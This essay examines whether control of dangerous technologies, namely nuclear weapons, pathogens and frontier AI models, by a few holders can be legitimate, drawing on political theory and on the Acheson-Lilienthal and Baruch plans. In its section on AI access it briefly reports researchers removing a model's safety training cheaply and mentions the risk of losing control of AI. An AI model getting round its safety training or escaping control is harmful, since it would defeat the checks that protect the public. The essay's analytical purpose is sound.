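# Powerful technology that only a few can hold: the case for control by a small group and the problem of its legitimacy

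## Why some technologies cannot be shared, and what makes control over them legitimate

Some technologies are so dangerous, costly or hard to divide that only a few states, companies or institutions hold them. Examples include nuclear weapons and laboratory stocks of the most dangerous pathogens. Governments and AI companies now argue over whether the most capable AI models belong in the same group. A *holder* can use the technology directly and decide who else may use it. The *excluded* are people and states affected by the holders' decisions who neither hold the technology nor choose those who do. The dispute over control by a small group is about whether holders can have any right to decide for the excluded, and on what terms.

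The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* of 1968, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out who may have nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. These five may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate on disarmament, while every other member gives up the right to make or acquire any. In the preamble, the parties say that a nuclear war would bring devastation "upon all mankind" and that proliferation, the spread of the weapons to more holders, would make such a war more likely. The danger of proliferation is a reason to keep the number of holders small, but if a war would devastate everyone, it is hard to see why only those few should have a say in whether it happens.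 They also qualified by testing early, not by having the wisest or most restrained governments.

### Four reasons for not sharing

People who say a technology "cannot be shared" may mean any of four things, and which one they mean affects what those excluded from it can reasonably ask for.

One reason to limit access is misuse, since a single malicious or careless user can do great harm. The risk grows with the number of users, even if nearly all of them are decent. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With *n* holders, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.5 percent for five holders and about 9.5 percent for a hundred. This calculation leaves out anything holders might do to restrain or defend against one another, and much of the argument for wide distribution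 relies on those effects.

Some technologies are too expensive for most states and firms to duplicate, even though nobody forbids them to do so. Others give a state a military advantage that it would lose by sharing them.

The last reason some technologies cannot be shared is that they involve a single decision that nobody can split up. In *The All-Affected Principle*, the political theorists Fung and Gray take their example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Giving every country its own sulphur gun would not let each one choose its own climate, because they all share one atmosphere.

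The four reasons do not apply equally to the technologies most often discussed together. In the table, a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

| Reason | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Strong: one weapon can destroy a city | Strong: with a contagious agent, an accident may be enough | Strong for some capabilities, such as attacks on software; weak for most everyday uses |
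| Cost | Partial: weapons material is slow and expensive to make, yet nine states are known or believed to have the weapons today | Weak: microbes multiply by themselves, though secure laboratories are expensive | Strong for training a model, weak for copying a finished one |
| Military advantage | Strong | Weak for contagious agents, which can come back on the attacker | Strong where a model helps in war or espionage |
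| Indivisible decision | Applies to starting a nuclear war, not to owning weapons | Applies to destroying the last stocks of a virus | Applies to building superintelligence at all, not to ordinary use |

Frontier AI is hard to classify. Few organisations have the money to train a leading model, but once the model exists, its parameters are a file that is easy to copy. The cost of training therefore limits the number of developers but gives none of them a reason to keep others from using the result. The problem of an indivisible decision arises only with superintelligence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports an argument by prominent researchers that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent imposes on people something that nobody may impose. If a mistake in building it would affect everyone, it matters little which laboratory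 makes the mistake.

Each reason for not sharing a technology also calls for a different remedy. Vetting users addresses the risk of misuse, and pooling money addresses cost. If a decision cannot be divided, more people need a way to take part in it. Military advantage is different because it gives only the holder and its allies a reason to restrict access. A state that cites misuse while protecting a military advantage is asking those it excludes to make a sacrifice for someone else's benefit, and they have good cause to check which of the two reasons motivates it.

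### The technology, its use, its benefits and a say over it

Even a sound case against sharing may cover less than it seems to. Those who hold a technology can share or withhold four things: the technology itself (the warhead, the sample, the model's parameters), its use, its benefits, and a say over what happens to it.

Article V of the NPT, now little remembered, keeps all four apart. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Article V requires the parties to ensure that the benefits of such peaceful explosions reach the non-nuclear members without discrimination, at a charge that is as low as possible and excludes research and development. Members were to obtain these benefits through an international body in which the non-nuclear states had "adequate representation". Suppose a member had wanted a harbour. A nuclear-weapon state would have brought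 the device and kept control of it throughout, since the treaty bars any transfer. The member would have had the use of one explosion and then the harbour, and the non-nuclear states as a group would have had a say over the service, but none of them would have gained a bomb. This is limited evidence, because Article V is only a written promise and gives those states a say over the explosions provided as a service, not over the arsenals. Still, it shows that negotiators in the middle of the Cold War thought the four things could be separated.

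AI companies similarly separate the use of a technology from the technology itself when they offer *structured access*, which lets vetted users work with a model through a controlled service while the company keeps the model. The benefits can also reach people who never use the model, such as patients who take a drug it helped to design. Outsiders would have a say only if they had power over who gets access and on what conditions. A developer that releases an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, gives away both the technology and its use and cannot take them back.

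The danger that justifies keeping the technology from people is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to deny them a say over it, because holding a hearing or a vote doesn't arm anyone. The serious objection is that a body with a say might vote to spread the technology, or might take so long to agree that a less careful developer builds it first.

### The right to decide and the belief in that right

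Whether people excluded from a technology should accept its holder's decisions depends on the holder's *legitimacy*, meaning its right to make those decisions. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this right from the belief that it exists. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely think it does. Opinion polls measure only the belief, or *perceived legitimacy*. A holder with good publicity may be widely seen as legitimate without having any right to decide, while a body that has the right may be unpopular. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because institutions that democratic publics regard as illegitimate lose the support they need to work.

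On Buchanan and Keohane's account, an institution has the right to rule only if the people who run it are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. Those subject to the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on liking the particular rule. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason even for a rule she thinks silly. This second condition is especially important in the nuclear case. A government that believes a bomb would make its country safer has what it sees as a good argument for building one, and any duty to refrain must hold despite that argument.

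Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. People disagree too deeply about justice for it to be a condition of legitimacy, and progress towards justice requires working institutions. So people excluded from control can criticize the arrangement as unfair and press for its reform, yet still have reason not to wreck it.

### Input, output and procedure

A small group's right to control such a technology could rest on two kinds of legitimacy. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf based the distinction on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998), *input legitimacy* comes from participation or consent, so binding decisions must come from the authentic preferences of those they bind. *Output legitimacy* comes from good results, which means that decisions must serve the common interest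 of those people, and that rights, courts and other checks must stop rulers from serving themselves.

Scharpf also explained why borders complicate both. The German central bank's interest-rate policy may be legitimate in Germany yet put people out of work in France, where nobody chose it. A democratic government that holds a dangerous technology is in a similar position, with more at stake, because its own voters can authorise it but most of the people at risk are not its voters. A worldwide majority vote would not by itself solve this, since on Scharpf's account people accept being outvoted only by those with whom they share a sense of common identity. Requiring unanimous consent takes less trust, but it lets any party block a solution.

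The two kinds of legitimacy need not carry equal weight. Scharpf wrote in a later essay that some colleagues had criticised him for treating results as equal to participation, which they thought distorted the democratic principle. On reflection, he instead gave results priority, arguing that political rule exists to deal with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Anyone who defends control by a few holders because they keep the world safe is making this type of argument. Taken to its extreme, it becomes *guardianship*, rule by a qualified few because they know better than the public what serves it.

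*Procedural legitimacy* comes from how a body makes decisions, for example whether it publishes its rules, gives reasons and allows review and appeal. The political scientist Vivien Schmidt called this throughput legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), and described it as governing "with the people". Schmidt hoped then that input, output and procedure could strengthen one another. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add a warning that is important for companies. Good results may partly make up for weak participation, and the reverse, but good procedure does not make up for weak participation or poor results, and bad procedure can cast doubt on both participation and results. An AI company that publishes its criteria for access and answers appeals has done something worthwhile, but it has not thereby obtained anyone's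 consent.

### Those affected and those dominated

Input legitimacy does not specify whose input counts. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all, and its modern use to the American political theorist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he immediately listed problems with it. Neighbours in the same city would vote on different questions, depending on whether schools or zoning affected them. People who pay more tax might claim a greater say. And because American policy has profound consequences in Latin America, the principle might imply that Latin Americans should vote in American elections.

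A rival principle holds that those *subject* to an authority should have influence over it. The two principles give very different answers for nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state gives no orders to a farmer on another continent, so he is not its subject, yet its war could ruin his harvest and kill him. Dahl's Latin American joke is almost literally true of him.

Theorists disagree about how much influence the principle requires. The philosopher Robert Goodin, as Fung and Gray report, would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Others would settle for less, such as standing to speak before a decision, the freedom to protest, or a legal duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect outsiders. Some treat the principle only as a warning that something may be wrong when people suffer serious effects and have no means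 of influence. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, gives a reason for patience about the vote. Mass voting came very late when countries democratised at home, and among the early steps were limits on the ruler's arbitrary power and ways of holding the ruler to account. A demand that excluded people have at least those two things is much harder to dismiss as utopian than a demand for a global vote.

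The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere with her arbitrarily, whether or not anybody ever does (Rost summarises this account in an article on whether a superintelligent AI could ever govern legitimately). Being subject to such a capacity is *domination*. The standard example is the slave of a kindly master, who may go years without a harsh word and is still a slave. In the same way, the holder of a powerful technology can dominate the people excluded from it even with a spotless record, so good results do not remove their complaint, but effective control does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines the test as whether people have the practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. Rost rated six existing arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing software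 to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, and found that non-domination and legitimacy came under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct a system or the resilience of the institution. The ratings are one author's judgement, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

These ideas do not yet add up to a test that one could apply to an actual institution. Buchanan and Keohane built one for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, after rejecting three simpler tests. Consent by states will not do, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democratic states is better, but a weak democracy often cannot afford to refuse, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners. Global democracy would require a global public, and there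 is none. What they propose instead has five parts:

- *Consent of democratic states.* Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should consent, and go on consenting. A single hold-out does not settle the matter, but without such consent there is a strong presumption against the institution.
- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, among them physical security, freedom from slavery and forced occupation, and subsistence.
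- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of transition.
- *Institutional integrity.* Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and declared goals. In the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme for Iraq more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the worst charge was that the UN's overseers had not followed the UN's own rules of accountability.
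- *Openness to outside checking.* Outsiders must be able to get usable information about whether the institution meets the other conditions, and to dispute the terms on which it answers for itself, including to whom.

Openness matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Outsiders can rarely tell directly whether a secretive body is effective or honest, but they can tell whether it refuses to be examined. Buchanan and Keohane compare such a body to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic look at the car, in which case the buyer may fairly assume the worst. They also warn against asking only whether an institution is accountable, without asking to whom. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors.

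The standard is harder to apply when the holder is a nuclear power or an AI company. It was meant for institutions that states create, whereas a company that trains a powerful model starts without any state's consent to decide for others. Openness is also harder, since some technical details would help the next builder. Buchanan and Keohane treat transparency as a very strong presumption that good reasons can rebut, which seems about right here, provided the exception stays narrow. A good reason to keep secret how a weapon is built is not necessarily a reason to hide the names of those who decide on its use, or their criteria.

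The third difficulty is that the standard allows exceptions. Moral acceptability, benefit and integrity are matters of degree, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate if no workable alternative exists, life without it would be bad enough, and it has the means and the will to correct the failure. A holder of a catastrophic technology will nearly always say that the alternative is bad enough. Much of what follows depends on whether that is true and who gets to judge it. The standard is also more lenient than the all-affected principle, since for now it does not require everyone affected to take part in evaluating an institution's goals and policies.

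### Four answers

Some people think that if one misuse of a technology could be catastrophic, a small number of capable and restrained holders should keep it and justify their control by the safety and benefits they provide to everyone else. Others would give it to a single institution owned jointly by all states, so that no country or company has it as a private advantage. A third group thinks concentrated power is the greater danger, and would spread the technology widely enough for holders to check one another and for ordinary people to defend themselves. A fourth group thinks nobody should build the technology until the public, whose lives are at stake, has agreed to it.

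## The case for a few holders

The case for control by a few rests on only two premises: a single misuse could do irreparable harm, and every additional holder adds some chance of misuse. Neither premise requires the holders to be wise, so someone who thinks poorly of every government that now has nuclear weapons can accept both and still not want another government to have such weapons.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

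If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, each has a 1 − *p* chance of not causing one. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.1 percent a year, as in the earlier illustration, the combined yearly chance rises from about 0.5 percent with five holders to about 18 percent with 200, roughly one for every country, and about 63 percent with 1,000. Nobody has measured *p* for any real technology. For a thousand holders to pose the same risk as five, each would have to be 200 times as careful.

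By the same formula, risk still accumulates with only a few holders, but more slowly. Five holders over forty years run the same total risk as 200 holders in one year, again about 18 percent. Keeping the number small gives people time, which they have to use to make each holder safer or to build defences.

Holders also differ in how dangerous they are. If a sixth holder with a 5 percent yearly risk joins five careful ones, the total risk rises from 0.5 to about 5.5 percent. Who the holders are can therefore matter more than how many there are. This is a problem for rules like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which recognises nuclear-weapon states by the date of their first test. It is also doubtful that the holders' risks are independent, because rivals can provoke each other in a crisis. Finally, the formula leaves out both defence by other holders and abuse of power by the holders themselves.

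### The most optimistic actor decides

The argument holds even if everyone is well-meaning and careful. The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups whose members all want the common good and can each act alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The most optimistic member has made the decision for all of them. In a large group, the most optimistic estimate of an action's value is likely to be too high, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth.

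Let *V* be the true value of some initiative to the world, which is negative if the initiative is harmful. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The probability that a given person goes ahead with a harmful initiative is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*. The probability that at least one of the *N* does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. This is the misuse formula with honest mistakes in place of misuse. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, one person makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time, and at least one of four people makes it about 50 percent of the time.

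Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at an American magazine, the *Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought it more important to end the secrecy that let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Releasing an open-weight AI model is similar, because a single developer can decide to do it and nobody can recall the file afterwards.

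There are other cures besides reducing the number of people who can act. People can share their evidence. They can also set a higher threshold, going ahead only if their estimate is high enough to allow for everyone else having held back. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that the curse doesn't afflict every kind of agent. The group can also decide together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They resumed under guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference the following February.

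A majority vote works well in the model because it follows the middle estimate, so a single optimist cannot decide the outcome. But suppose two of the three people able to launch an initiative favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues say a vote among everyone affected might seem morally better than a vote among the three, but they leave open who should vote. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for deciding jointly than for letting a few decide. It favours a few holders mainly when the people able to act cannot find one another, will not respect the result, or can do something irreversible before anyone votes.

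Bostrom and colleagues also raise a doubt about their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. One possible answer is that people more readily remember the unilateral acts that turned out well. But the disclosures in the *Progressive* and Ellsberg cases were both about what a small group was doing in secret, and a norm against acting alone would have protected that group from scrutiny.

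### The vulnerable world

The argument for strong control rests on the possibility of a destructive technology that is easier to obtain than a nuclear weapon. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, Bostrom argues, any capable science student could have destroyed a city, and in a population of billions some would have done it.

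The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world has no dependable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

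Persuasion and deterrence help little against the few people who would use such technology to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be, and with some technologies one such person would be enough. The remaining option is to control what people are able to do. But Bostrom describes four kinds of danger, and limiting a technology to a few holders clearly helps with only one of them.

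| Danger | Bostrom's illustration | What would contain it | Would a small number of holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks in advance, and global governance where states refuse to police | Yes, if the ingredients are scarce enough to control |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | Nuclear forces that could not survive a surprise attack | Global governance | Not by itself, since two holders are enough for a war |
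| Very many people each do slight damage for private gain | Global warming several times worse than it is | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing | Little, since the damaging activity is an ordinary one |
| A technology carries a hidden risk of disaster | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Caution by the first user and by everyone who follows | Only if the few are also cautious |

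Even measures against dangerous individuals can be mild while some ingredient is still scarce. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone else, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. The case for much stronger control depends on three conditions: the materials are everywhere, no good defence exists, and the danger appears with little warning. A state would then have to watch everybody. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears cameras and microphones and software looks for suspicious activity. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Such a system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread in days, so the system would have to exist before anyone knew it was necessary.

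Bostrom does not recommend building a system of global surveillance and world government. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might never allow a change of course. He also accepts that, as far as this one argument goes, a single dominant superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would be enough, and that the means need not be fully legitimate. So even if the hypothesis is true, it shows that somebody needs to control certain technologies, but not who has the right to control them.

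### Keeping AI capabilities from dangerous users

A few holders can control an AI model while many people use it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a trained model is both information, a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use. Sharing only some of the information does not work well, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and the rest could not use it at all.

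Structured access lets people use a model without having its file, which allows two sorts of control. Controls on use let the developer vet customers, forbid certain purposes, watch for violations and cut off offenders. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model, or building a copy, to escape those rules. The developer can also withdraw access if a capability proves more dangerous than expected, which it couldn't do with a published file. Anthropic relied on this kind of control in its restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026.

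An open-weight release gives up all of this. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from an open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the versions other people make from it. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access rather than closing all models. Small models for learning are open to anyone, more capable ones for research may require registration, and the most capable are available only to vetted organisations whose use is recorded. Each model is assessed on its capability, autonomy, intended use and the stakes of its field, and goes into the highest tier that any of these calls for. This partly answers the complaint about exclusion, since it keeps from the public only the models whose misuse would be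 serious. But nobody has yet shown that a regulator could draw the boundaries between tiers reliably.

A company can do little about someone who trains a dangerous model elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep the most dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Under its test, a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The paper counts engineered diseases as dangerous because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. It also counts attacks on power grids and water systems, where faults in old software may go uncorrected for years. Software that is updated often, such as a web browser, is easier to defend. The test could therefore give different results for two uses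 of the same model, and those results could change as defences improve.

Their plan for non-proliferation has three parts:

- *Compute security* means treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips are where they should be, and a chip could estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down if someone smuggled it abroad.
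- *Information security* means protecting a model's parameters and sensitive research from theft.
- *AI security* means building safeguards into models and services so that they detect and refuse malicious requests.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for several holders and against a monopoly. An American project to build superintelligence before everyone else would give China reason to sabotage it, whether China expected the project to succeed or to go out of control. They expect the great powers to deter one another from any such attempt by threatening sabotage, while all of them keep the technology from terrorists. The great powers do share an interest in keeping it from terrorists, which makes the plan more realistic than one that depends on goodwill. Its weak point is the question of who counts as "rogue". Terrorists are an easy case, but the plan would also exclude small states, and the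 powers that classify a state as a pariah would be the same ones that keep the technology.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a different group of holders in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, moving quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. The coalition would use its lead to achieve military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. These holders at least answer to voters, which gives them a better claim than an early test date does. But the plan offered outsiders only a share of the benefits, with no vote on the technology. The objection that Hendrycks and colleagues make to a monopoly also applies, because rivals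 who expect a permanently superior opponent have a motive to act before its lead is secure.

By September 2026 Amodei had shifted his emphasis. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Those measures restrain the leading developers, while the 2024 proposal mostly sought to restrain their rivals. The two views are compatible, since a developer with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. It is harder to persuade a rival to cooperate on the pace while trying to keep it behind.

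### The claim to legitimacy

Defenders of all these proposals justify them mainly by their results. They claim what Scharpf calls output legitimacy, because the holders prevent a catastrophe that would kill the excluded along with everyone else, so the excluded benefit from an arrangement they did not choose. Defenders add that asking everybody, the usual alternative, is impossible here. Bostrom gives the example of an imagined history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the secret. Getting the whole world's informed consent to keep the secret would likewise require revealing it to everyone.

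The mathematics of the unilateralist's curse provides another argument against requiring universal consent, though not against a majority vote, because it works in reverse when anyone can block a decision. Suppose that a safety agreement would be as good for the world as the earlier initiative was bad, and that four states must all approve it. If each judges it with the same random error, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again about 50 percent. With nearly 200 states, it is close to certain that at least one will.

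Szilard's problem is also less general than defenders need it to be. It arises only when explaining the danger is enough to create it. The public can debate who may use an AI model skilled at breaking into computers without seeing the model's parameters. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues add in *Democratising AI* that if the public has influence over such decisions and prefers to restrict a model, the restriction is itself a democratic outcome.

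Shevlane uses a similar distinction against those who think open release gives power to the public. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no power over how others use it. An employee with access to surveillance software, for example, still cannot use it on her boss. This is a good reply to the claim that openness is automatically democratic, but it doesn't show that a developer who keeps the model has a right to set the rules. Shevlane accepts that governments or independent bodies may have to set them.

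### Dahl's objection to guardianship

Robert Dahl's *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) examines the case for guardianship, or rule by experts. Dahl thought that citizens of democracies had in practice left decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group, and he took the case for doing so seriously. An ordinary voter knows little about missiles or deterrence, and a mistake could kill everyone, so if guardianship is ever justified, it should be justified for nuclear weapons.

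Dahl answered that guardians would need more than technical knowledge. They would also have to know which ends are worth pursuing, and be reliably disposed to pursue them instead of their own interests. Training in physics or strategy provides neither. An expert may be able to say how likely a threat of retaliation is to deter an attack, but has no special authority on whether a country should risk its own cities to protect an ally, because that depends on what people value and how much danger they will accept for it.

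Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, feared that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked his fellow physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Only physicists could have calculated the risk, but physics could not settle how much risk to every living person was acceptable, and almost none of those people knew that anyone was choosing a limit. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend staying near Compton's limit with AI, and worry that governments in a race might accept a chance above 10 percent of losing control. Compton's limit may well be sensible, but the same objection applies to whoever sets it for AI.

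Defenders can reply that delegation is different from guardianship. Voters let central bankers set interest rates and regulators approve medicines, and this is generally considered compatible with democracy. A public that understood the danger might well choose to leave a technology with a few experts under strict rules. This seems to be the defenders' best reply, but it requires them to show that the public, or representatives it can remove, actually delegated control, not just that doing so would be wise.

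The public must also have decided the matters on which experts have no special authority, above all what the technology is for and how much risk is acceptable. They need enough information to tell whether the experts are keeping to those terms, which may require inspectors with access to secrets that the public cannot see. They must also be able to take the authority back. A regulator can correct a mistake about a medicine by withdrawing approval, but a nuclear launch or the loss of control over an AI system might be irreversible, so the power to revoke authority is of little use unless people can use it before the decisive step. An AI company that chooses its own users under its own policy does not meet these conditions merely by employing good experts. Toh and Jain want an independent body to set the tiers. That body would come closer to meeting the conditions, provided that it answered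 to someone the public could replace.

Even a perfect delegation binds only the people who made it. A national holder can justify its control to people in other countries only by its results, unless it also gives them some say.

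## The case for one holder owned in common

Other countries could gain a say by becoming part-owners of the technology through a single institution with many member states. No state would hold the technology alone. Having only one holder leaves fewer places it could leak from, and the members' votes supply some of the input legitimacy that a national holder lacks. The drawbacks are that everyone depends on one body and that states able to build the technology themselves have to give up doing so. Governments debated such a body for atomic energy in 1946 and created one for communications satellites in 1964. Current proposals for AI mostly copy the satellite organisation, but the problem they have to solve looks more like the one posed by atomic energy.

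### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee on the control of atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the committee asked consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer for a policy and had a detailed plan by March.

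The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would carry out all the "intrinsically dangerous" work itself. They rejected a treaty banning atomic weapons, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says would offer "no promise of adequate security" even with international inspectors. The authority would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including most research and the running of safer power reactors. The authority would keep re-examining the line between dangerous and safe work, because new knowledge might move it.

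Ownership by the authority makes inspection easier. An inspector who visits a national plant has to work out what it is for. But if only the authority may lawfully run such a plant, finding anyone else running one is enough to establish a violation. The authority's staff would also do the leading research in the field, so they would know what misuse looked like.

Each of the authority's plants would stand in a country with its own army, so the consultants did not expect the authority to defend them by force. They wanted plants and stockpiles spread among the nations, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no lead over others that could do the same. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that after a seizure the government would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, and everyone would know what it had done. The consultants applied this reasoning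 to their own country too. While all the plants were in the United States, other nations could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own, which is very nearly Pettit's complaint about domination.

They were vaguer about who would control the authority. Some UN body, "perhaps the Security Council itself", would oversee it roughly as committees of Congress oversee federal agencies.

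### The veto and the order of steps

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the authority and added punishments. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists offences that include possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the authority's property, obstructing its work and running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch wanted quick and certain penalties because he thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

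Under the UN Charter, however, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic". They had a point, because punishing a great power might still mean war even if no country could veto the punishment. The original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan.

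The Soviet Union saw the veto as protection against being outvoted. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account unsympathetic to the plan, says that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". Gromyko, the Soviet representative, rejected the plan on 24 July.

The two governments also disagreed about what should come first. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its knowledge of how to make them. Gromyko had proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that June.

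If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would already have let foreigners survey its uranium, while the United States would still have had its bombs and factories. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assures American readers that in a breakdown "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". If the Soviet plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would already have destroyed their bombs and would have had no reliable way to discover a secret Soviet programme. In a later General Assembly debate, according to the United Nations record, a critic objected that the Soviet plan was a ban without effective means of enforcement. Smaller steps would have reduced what each side risked at any one time, but one side would still have had to go first.

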